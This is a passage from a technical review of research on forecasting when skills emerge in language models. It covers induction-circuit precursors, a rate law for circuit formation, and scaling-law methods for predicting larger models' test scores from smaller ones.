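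In ordinary text, though, the word before the current one often helps predict the next. Howe therefore built a language with this property and again trained ten models that could not acquire induction. This time the previous-token head formed in all ten, between steps 650 and 4,400, and the rule gave a false alarm in every run.

A combined rule fixed this by raising an alarm only when the same test showed both that the previous-token head had formed and that the model already had a slight advantage on repeated text. Howe had specified the rule before the experiment. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs that did acquire induction, it ranked the runs in the exact order they acquired it, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. With only ten blocked runs, the actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as about 26%.

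The slight advantage on repeated text probably determined when most of these alarms went off, since the previous-token head forms early in this language. In the original language, however, the same kind of early improvement did not correlate with the emergence date (rank correlation −0.03), so it is unclear which of the two signals a forecaster should use to predict timing in a third language.

### A fraction of the wait

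The lead of 975 steps varied with the training settings. Halving the learning rate made it 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. When Howe pooled 80 runs from all the experiments, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the time from the start of training to emergence. The

middle half of the runs fell between 82.5% and 86.5%, and the full range was 73.9% to 89.8%. An alarm at step 5,000 therefore points to emergence near step 5,930. The fixed-interval rule had passed the first two blind tests because the changes made in those tests had not altered the pace of training much.

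Howe found this pattern after the fact and then checked it in the third blind test. No one has yet explained why the value is 0.843. It is less surprising that the fraction stays roughly constant, because a change that slows all of training by the same factor delays both milestones in proportion.

### What failed on grokking

Howe had developed the scoring rules on 466 grokking runs, where forecasting went less well. The runs included transformers trained on modular arithmetic and small networks trained on images of digits. Many came from experiments that deliberately sped up, delayed or prevented generalization. In one, *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026), an additional training objective pulled the internal vectors of certain sums together. Within 50,000 epochs, 22 of 30 networks generalized when the objective grouped sums by their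 correct answers, but none of 20 did when it grouped them at random. Networks without this objective took a median of about 20,000 epochs to generalize, so the 20 that failed were probably not just slow.

On the images, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, with no false alarms on runs that had learned the wrong structure. But its warning time fell sharply when Howe calibrated it on ordinary runs and tested it on the altered ones. It had kept false alarms low partly by tracking the weight norm, and the alterations broke the usual link between the norm and generalization. A forecast from the norm alone gave a median warning of zero steps in the same test. A simpler probe of the network's representations still gave thousands of steps of warning, but it was prone to false alarms in other experiments.

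No forecaster worked on the arithmetic runs with false alarms limited to 5%. Some of the blocked networks had formed much of the right structure and showed stronger signs of progress than successful networks did before their jump. Thresholds fitted to either arithmetic or images didn't work on the other. The label-free probe's apparent warning of 34,200 steps came mostly from detecting whether Howe had altered the run.

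One design, which combined the representation probe with a range of weight norms within which grokking is possible, still partly worked. Howe took that range from earlier experiments instead of fitting it to these runs. On the altered image runs, the design still gave a median warning of 12,400 steps, about half of the delay.

### A rate law for circuits

Howe's multiplier is an empirical regularity. Dong tries to derive such a number, by treating the formation of a circuit like the formation of a crystal, in which nothing lasting happens until enough pieces come together by chance. The rate at which a circuit forms is

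J = N × ν × σ(c) × e^(−βK) − D

and the average wait is one divided by this rate. The terms are:

- N, the number of sites where the circuit could form, chiefly attention heads that are not yet committed to other work;
- ν, the number of attempts per step, or how often the noise in training tries out a new arrangement;
- σ(c), the drive, which depends on the share c of the training data that exercises the skill;
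- e^(−βK), the chance that an attempt succeeds, where K is the number of parts that must fall into place together and β is the cost of each;
- D, the rate at which training destroys the circuit or its beginnings.

Dong estimates that each additional part multiplies the wait by about 1.3 in Pythia models, which corresponds to a β of about 0.23. In an artificial parity task, one additional part multiplied the wait by at least 11.

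Because of D, the drive has to exceed a minimum before a circuit can form. Dong continued training a 70-million-parameter Pythia model on plain text mixed with repeated passages. Induction never formed in 12 runs with 26% repeated passages or less, but it formed in four of five runs at 28%. At 20%, it did not form even with batches eight times as large, so more data of the same composition did not help.

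A circuit can also disappear after it forms. Dong formed eight circuits in an artificial task, then cut the share of data that used them. All eight survived at a share of 2%, two at 0.1%, and none at zero. The minimum share needed to keep a circuit seems to arise from competition with other skills, since Dong found no minimum when the task was diluted with random tokens, which contain nothing to learn.

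The leap theorems and a physical argument both justify the exponential term. The physical argument assumes that training noise mixes the weights so thoroughly before the circuit forms that their starting values no longer matter and the chance of success is the same at each moment. Nobody has proved this for transformers, as Dong acknowledges. If it holds, waiting is memoryless, meaning that a network that has trained for 5,000 steps without forming the circuit is no closer to forming it than one that has just begun.

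### Missing parts, not total parts

If the law is right, parts that a network already has should not add to the wait. Dong tested this with parity. At certain points in a sequence, a transformer had to give the parity of K bits from a window of five positions. Dong first taught it the parity of some of these bits, then switched to all K. These are the median times when three bits were missing:

| Bits in the full parity | Bits already learned | Steps to learn the rest |
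|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4,550 |
| 4 | 1 | 6,225 |
| 5 | 2 | 5,412 |

The longest wait was 1.37 times the shortest, and the difference was similar with four bits missing. When networks had to learn every bit from scratch, the wait grew about 13-fold from the smallest parity to the largest.

The result fits the law, but it would also follow from the leap conjecture, in which only newly required inputs count, so it doesn't specifically support the comparison with crystals. The medians are also imprecise, since all three 95% intervals include the whole range from 1,275 to 8,050 steps. The small window adds a confound, because the search became easier as the parity grew, which could have hidden some effect of total size. Three missing bits among five positions can be any of ten sets, but only four sets remain if the network already knows one bit, and one if it knows two.

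An earlier version of the test used sums instead of parities, and Dong withdrew most of it because the networks had learned an algebraic shortcut that needed only two parts, however many numbers the sum contained. The first clue was that the networks learned a sum of four numbers faster than a sum of three.

Dong also looked for the circuits behind seven skills in trained Pythia models of three sizes, and removed one part at a time. In the 32 cases with at least two necessary parts, removing one left a median of 17% of the skill, whereas removing a random head left all of it. If each part contributed separately, between 50% and 83% should have remained. The comparison is partly circular, because Dong counts a head as a part only if removing it destroys the skill. It also uses only finished circuits, so it doesn't show that the parts had to form together.

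### The precursor clock

The most practical consequence of the law is a ratio. If one part of a circuit forms first as a precursor, and the other factors are equal, then

(average time to the skill) / (average time to the precursor) = e^(β(K−1))

Dong counts two parts in an induction circuit, so the ratio is e^β. Dong estimated this ratio as 1.241 from five Pythia models and then held it constant. If the previous-token head passes its threshold at step 800, induction should follow at about step 993. On six Pythia models not used in the estimate, the median error was 5%, and all six predictions were within the 25% error margin Dong had set in advance. In OLMo-1B, a model from another developer, the measured ratio was 1.244.

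Dong's ratio of 1.241 means the precursor appears at 0.81 of the time to emergence, close to Howe's 0.84. This agreement is encouraging because they studied different models, but it may be partly luck, since Dong's threshold for the previous-token head was 0.5 and Howe's was 0.10.

The 5% error is weaker evidence of forecasting ability than it seems. Five of the six test models were versions of Pythia trained on data without duplicates, and the whole Pythia family shares one batch size and one context size. In all five Pythia models that Howe measured, induction jumped at the same checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens. Predicting the average date from the first five models might have done as well, but Dong doesn't report that comparison. Dong instead compared the previous-token head with 200 random heads, whose median error was 42.5%. The dates are also interpolations between widely spaced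 checkpoints.

The precursor's regular timing also fits poorly with the theory behind the forecast, which assumes that waiting times are memoryless. In that case, only their average would be predictable. After a precursor that leads by 975 steps on average, a 90% interval would run from 50 to about 2,900 steps, but Howe's leads ranged only from 825 to 1,125. In Dong's own experiments, waiting times were nearly fixed when a circuit was easy to form and memoryless only when it was hard. Induction in these models seems to be one of the easy circuits, for which the precursor predicts timing well but the assumption used to derive the ratio doesn't hold.

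Dong presents the clock as a counterexample to Baherwani and colleagues' finding that emergence dates depend heavily on the seed. But Dong's test models differ in size and data as well as seed, so they don't settle the question. Howe's runs differ only in seed, but their emergence dates didn't vary much. A harder test would be to forecast when skills emerge in runs like those of Baherwani and colleagues, where the same skill appeared at widely different steps even though only the seed changed.

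### A deadline for learning a withheld skill

The law also implies that a skill can arrive too late. As a model trains on other data, its heads take on other work and N shrinks. Dong tested this by training the 70-million-parameter model on plain text for a while before adding the repeated passages:

| Steps on plain text first | Steps until induction formed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 506 |
| 600 | 1,108 |
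| 1,200 | 1,115 |
| 3,600 | Not within 4,400 steps |

This model's deadline for learning the skill was about 3,200 steps. Models with 160 and 410 million parameters could still learn it after 6,000 and 8,000 steps, respectively. An engineer would not have noticed when the ability to learn the skill disappeared, because the validation loss kept falling smoothly.

The deadline depends on the data mixture. Raising the share of repeated passages to about 71% allowed induction to form even in a model that was past the deadline. Resetting the query and key weights, which determine where heads attend, also allowed induction to form in all six models. Resetting the value and output weights, which determine what a head passes on, worked in none of six. This is good evidence that the model had run out of free attention patterns.

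Dong proves that a deadline exists in a simplified model. The proof that more data cannot easily undo the deadline doesn't need the mixing assumption. However, the simplified model is given each token's task. Dong also predicted that the free heads would disappear exponentially, leaving practically none of 32 after 16,000 steps, but five remained. The exact step counts apply only to this set-up, which processes far less text per step than normal pretraining.

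The previous-token head kept growing during the wait, even as induction became impossible to learn. This is the most important detail for forecasting, because a rule based only on this head would have produced a false alarm, as it did in Howe's second language.

### What wider use would require

Both methods need a known precursor, and few skills have one. Even for induction, whether the precursor comes first depends on how it is defined. In the unreviewed preprint *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) counted specialized heads in three models with about a billion active parameters. OLMo 1B had three strong induction heads by 23 billion tokens but did not have 30 previous-token heads until 117 billion, so by that count the precursor came after the skill. Howe and Dong avoid this problem by tracking only the strongest previous-token head. A monitor also has to search all the heads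 at every checkpoint, because heads can join or leave the circuit during training. Only about a third of the induction heads that Xu found at formation or at the end of training qualified both times.

It is harder to use induction to predict when the skills that build on it will appear. Dong also tracked a task in which Pythia models had to infer a labelling rule from examples in the context. The models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters learned it at around step 3,900, but the 160-million-parameter model needed about 12,400 steps. The 70-million-parameter model never learned it in 143,000 steps, although it had formed induction heads early on. A forecaster who applied a fixed multiplier to the step at which induction heads formed would have predicted the skill far too early for the 160-million-parameter model and wrongly predicted that the 70-million-parameter model would learn it.

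To find such errors in advance, developers need training runs in which the skill is blocked. Howe proposes removing the data that teach the skill or limiting the architecture, and including cases where the precursor is useful for something else. This is feasible for small models, but for a large one, a blocked run costs as much as a normal run, and developers must know which data teach the skill before they can remove them.

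Estimating the interval requires many seeds, which public models rarely provide. Their checkpoints can at most confirm the order of events. In OLMo-2, for instance, Howe found the previous-token head but no copying ability at 1 billion tokens. Copying was present at the next checkpoint examined, at 21 billion, which is consistent with a multiplier of either 1.19 or 20.

Finally, any change to the training recipe must preserve the ratio between the two dates. The multiplier still held at one new learning rate in five small runs, but the grokking forecasters failed when the recipe changed. Howe recommends recalibrating after any change that could alter the pace of training. A developer who trains a model only once would have to calibrate on other, usually smaller, models.

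## Predicting from small models what larger ones will be able to do

Howe and Dong forecast events within a run already under way. A developer deciding whether to pay for a large run has to use smaller models instead to forecast the size, or the amount of computation, at which a skill will first appear. Computation is usually measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation.

Forecasts from small models can work for much larger models when the small ones already do the task fairly well. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) note in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's skills from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. Forecasting a skill is much harder when every existing model scores zero or no better than guessing.

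### When every small model scores near zero

Imagine two possible futures for a hard test. In both, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in computation. That amount is 3 for the steep curve and 1 for the shallow one:

| Training computation (FLOP) | Accuracy, steep curve | Accuracy, shallow curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.003% | 0.15% |
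| 10^20 | 0.06% | 0.4% |
| 10^21 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 10^23 | 82% | 8% |

Suppose the three smaller models each answer 100 questions and get 0, 0 and 1 right. This result is only about 1.6 times as likely under the steep curve as under the shallow one, so the forecaster can't tell whether the largest model will master the test or fail most of it.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in the unreviewed preprint *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give a real example. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve predicted almost 100% for the model with 32 billion parameters, which in fact scored 12%.

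### Counting rare successes

More attempts would distinguish the two curves. In 10,000 attempts, the model trained with 10^20 FLOP would succeed about 6 times under the steep curve and 41 times under the shallow one. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) used this idea in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* to build a method called PassUntil. A model answers the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of words, until it has succeeded r times. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and allowed up to about 100,000 attempts.

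To extrapolate, they used the kind of power law for the loss per token that also underlies Schaeffer's argument about all-or-nothing scores. For model size N and fitted constants c and α, it gives

success rate = e^(−c·N^(−α))

The negative logarithm of the success rate shrinks by the same factor with each tenfold increase in model size. Suppose a model with 10 million parameters succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and one with 100 million succeeds once in 1,000. The negative logarithms are 11.5 and 6.9, so the factor is 0.6. Multiplying by 0.6 again for each further tenfold increase gives a predicted success rate of 1.6% at 1 billion parameters and 8% at 10 billion.

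Hu and colleagues trained two series of models on different data and used those with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the scores of one with 2.4 billion. By their account, they could make the coding forecast before the largest model's training began. These are the results when they fitted each question separately, with help from the loss on reference answers:

| Task | Predicted success rate | Measured | Relative error |
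|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems, first series | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Coding problems, second series | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
| Questions about dates, second series | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Naming films from emoji, second series | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The 0.05% error in the abstract is the lowest of the four. Fitting one curve to each whole test gave errors of 9% to 21%. The forecasts also covered only a small increase in computation, since the largest model used about two and a half times as much as the next largest.

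The estimate r/K is also biased upwards for hard questions. With r = 1, a question with a true success rate of 1 in 1,000 gets an average estimate of about 7 in 1,000, because lucky early successes raise the average a lot. And the method doesn't work for multiple-choice tests, where correct guesses hide any small improvement.

A more serious problem for forecasting is that the success rate sometimes rose faster with model size than the formula allows. This happened in five of eight tasks built around unusual patterns. Hu and colleagues couldn't classify the other three because the smallest models succeeded too rarely. They could fit the five curves afterwards but don't claim to predict them. They suggest that a model may contain several circuits for a task, and that a circuit too weak to matter in small models can dominate in larger ones.

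For example, suppose one circuit succeeds 0.1% of the time at 100 million parameters and 0.2% at 1 billion, which extrapolates to 0.4% at 10 billion. A second circuit might almost never succeed at 100 million parameters, but succeed 0.03% of the time at 1 billion and 4% at 10 billion. The forecast would be about ten times too low, even with perfect measurements of the small models' overall success. Hu and colleagues tested only 20 questions per task. The good fit of a two-circuit curve also doesn't show that two circuits exist.

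### Loss as a common axis

Comparing models by size is awkward because a small model trained for a long time can match a larger one trained briefly. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du and colleagues, compares models by pretraining loss instead. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text and tested checkpoints on 12 tasks. Checkpoints with the same loss had similar scores, whatever the model's size.

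Du and colleagues found that scores on eight tasks improved steadily as the loss fell. Scores on the other four stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2, then rose. Those four were two exams, MMLU and the Chinese-language C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems. On the exams, the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability of the right option instead of accuracy.

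The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues offers one explanation. If networks learn skills in a fixed order, a network's loss indicates which skills it has learned. The order depends on how often the data require each skill, so the same loss should imply the same skills only for models trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites supporting work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that loss tracked capability across changes in size, architecture and tokenizer as long as the pretraining data stayed fixed.

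*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in an artificial recall task. Larger models acquired the skills after fewer training examples, but at nearly the same loss as smaller ones. In one test, though, the smallest model acquired a skill at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest.

Once one model has crossed a threshold, a developer can use the predictable loss curve to estimate which other combinations of size and data will cross it. Until then, the developer can't tell from the flat scores where the threshold is. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens, but these stayed near chance on the four threshold tasks. The figure of 2.2 therefore comes from just three training runs, and it applies to their text mixture and tokenizer.

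### Why test scores stray from the loss

Even a perfect forecast of the loss may not give a good forecast of a test score. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced where the connection between loss and score weakens in multiple-choice tests. For each question in twelve benchmarks, they measured how closely the scores of models from five families followed the amount of computation used in training.

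They started with the probability a model gives to the right answer out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a science test, this probability had a rank correlation with computation above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they considered only the listed options and rescaled those probabilities to add up to one, the share of questions above 0.75 fell to about 40%. It fell further when they scored answers as right or wrong, and using the Brier score instead did not restore the correlation.

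The loss on the right answer doesn't measure how probable each wrong option is. If a model gives the right option 40%, it answers correctly when the three others have 20% each, but incorrectly when one of them has 60%. A larger model can even get a question wrong that a smaller one got right, despite having a lower loss. Suppose a small model gives the right option 2% and each wrong one 1%, with the remaining probability on text that isn't an option. If a larger model gives the right option 30% and a tempting wrong one 40%, the right answer has become 15 times more probable, but the score has dropped from one to zero. Predicting accuracy would therefore require predicting the probability of the strongest wrong option on each question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but with too much scatter to show that such forecasts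 would work.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often scores follow the loss in practice. They went back to 46 tasks from a study by Gadre and colleagues and checked for the relation

score = a·e^(c·x) + b

where x is the loss on a chosen validation text. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, followed it closely. On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy to fit or rose in a sudden jump.

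The choice of validation text can reverse a conclusion about which models are better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama corpus seemed better than models trained on another corpus, C4, when both had the same loss on C4 text. When Lourie and colleagues measured the loss on computer code instead, the C4 models seemed better. The testing procedure matters too. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction with scale in Gadre's data but improved cleanly in another study, which used a different number of answer options.

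The 39% figure describes one collection of models and tasks, so it isn't a general failure rate for forecasts. Some tasks without a trend might show one if the models covered a wider range of losses. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had no visible trend in one study because the models covered too narrow a range, but it had a clearer trend in the other study. Lourie and colleagues also acknowledge that better methods may make such forecasts more reliable.

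### Making the skill appear earlier

Snell and colleagues looked for a way to make small models cross the threshold themselves. They fine-tuned the models, which means training them further on examples of one task. A fine-tuned model begins to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than a model that gets only a few examples in its prompt. More fine-tuning data moves the threshold further towards weaker models. The method measures this shift and works backwards:

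1. Take checkpoints from a small model that can't yet do the task, and fine-tune each on different amounts of data.
2. For each amount D, find the loss E at which scores start to rise. The fitted curve is flat above E and a sloping straight line below it.
3. Fit the thresholds with E = k·(log D)^α + C. (In practice, Snell and colleagues fit all the curves at once.)
4. Extrapolate to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The result is the predicted threshold without fine-tuning.

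They fitted the law on checkpoints of OpenLLaMA with 3 billion parameters and compared the predictions with models of 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the true threshold. They then removed the later checkpoints to find out how early the prediction would have worked:

| Task | Computation needed for the skill, relative to the models used for the forecast |
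|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These are the earliest successful predictions, and on GSM8K a later attempt with more data narrowly failed. Snell and colleagues also compared several versions of the law on the same four tasks, so their predictions could be less accurate on a new task. They don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. Fine-tuning may speed up a change inside the model or only bring out a skill the model already has.

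### Replacing scale with hints

Van Adrichem and colleagues make the test easier instead of retraining the model. In one version, they put the first part of a worked solution in the prompt. In another, they show the whole solution with some words masked. A setting H controls how much help the model gets, and H = 0 is the original test. Small models that fail the original test begin to succeed as H increases, and the researchers fit all the results with one curve:

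accuracy = the larger of F and L + (A − L)/(1 + e^(−(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)))

C is the logarithm of computation or model size, and the β values are fitted constants. F, L and A set the bottom and top of the curve. Under this law, help and scale are interchangeable. If β₁ is 2 per tenfold increase in computation and β₂ is 8, a hint of 0.25 has the same effect as ten times more computation. To forecast a larger model's performance, one sets H to zero and C to that model's value.

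The median error across GSM8K, AIME and Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very difficult questions) was 4.3 percentage points, compared with 21 for a curve fitted without hints. The tests included recent open models such as Qwen3.5. They excluded combinations in which every model scored zero or every model scored above zero, which focused them on cases where ordinary extrapolation works poorly.

The longest forecast used the Delphi models, a series trained on one data recipe. The researchers combined each small model's word predictions with those of a stronger model that had access to the solution. Using models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP, they predicted the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10^23 FLOP to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. The ordinary curve's prediction was 13 points too low. This thousandfold extrapolation is much longer than the fourfold extrapolation achieved with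 fine-tuning, but the two methods were tested on different models and by different standards of success.

The simpler hints were less reliable for predictions this far ahead. Beyond a tenfold increase in computation, one version predicted scores well below the true values and the other well above, so their average was accurate partly because the errors cancelled. The method also requires worked solutions, and the version that uses a stronger model gave poor forecasts when that model came from the same family as the small models.

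### Reinforcement learning and forecasts made in advance

Many current models gain reasoning skills after pretraining, through reinforcement learning that rewards successful answers. Some work on forecasting reasoning doesn't cover this stage. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that small models, with at most 1 billion parameters, assign to reasoning generated by much stronger ones, giving more weight to the parts that matter for the task. They report that, of the methods they compared, this one correlated most strongly with the reasoning scores of models with up to 32 billion parameters. They mainly use it to choose pretraining data.

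*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) studies reinforcement learning, but extrapolates within one training run. After 10% of the training steps, its method produced a model about as good as ordinary training does after 40%. This speeds up training, but doesn't predict how large a model must be for reinforcement learning to produce a new skill. The hint experiments include models that had further training after pretraining, but don't separate the effect of that training from the effect of size.

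Most of these scores also come from large models that already existed when researchers fitted their curves. Someone who knows the answer can adjust a method until it works, even unintentionally. Hu and colleagues say their coding forecast is an exception. According to van Adrichem and colleagues, Held also forecast the score of the largest Delphi model, using other developers' models to convert loss into accuracy because the smaller Delphi models all scored at chance.

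Snell and colleagues made a forecast they could not check. Each of the three LLaMA 2 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, solved less than 0.2% of the programming problems in the APPS benchmark. Using the fine-tuning law, Snell and colleagues predicted that if Meta continued the series on the same data, the skill would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval of 250 to 500 billion. The predicted loss threshold was only about 0.15 nats below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model. At this scale, an error of 0.1 nats, which they count as a success, would change the predicted size by a factor of roughly two or three.

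### From a size to a probability

With all these methods, researchers look for one curve or one threshold, but in the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the share of successful seeds rose gradually with model size. A forecast for such a skill needs two curves, one for the probability that a run succeeds and one for the score of a successful run. If 30% of runs succeed and score 80%, while the rest score zero, the average is 24%, a score that no single run gets.

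Averaging over seeds can still help to estimate the curve. Van Adrichem and colleagues had three seeds for each smaller Delphi model. Their forecasts using the stronger helper had a mean error of 3.3 points over nine sets of training models, compared with 10.2 points when they used only the original seed at each size. They had only one run of the largest model, so they couldn't measure how much its score would vary between seeds.

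Plotting performance against loss doesn't remove this uncertainty, because runs with similar overall losses can still differ in one skill, as in Zhao's MMLU experiment. A loss threshold such as 2.2 may therefore mark where success becomes likely rather than certain. Du and colleagues trained each of their three large models once, which is too few runs to tell.

The training step at which skills emerged also varied in the Pythia runs of Baherwani and colleagues, so a forecast should give the probability that a skill will appear by a stated step. Estimating that probability takes many small runs. If the skill appears in three of ten, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The forecast is also hard to check, because a developer usually trains the large model only once, and one outcome can't show that a forecast of 70% was wrong. Evaluating forecasters would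 require many skills and several large runs, since skills within one run may succeed or fail together.
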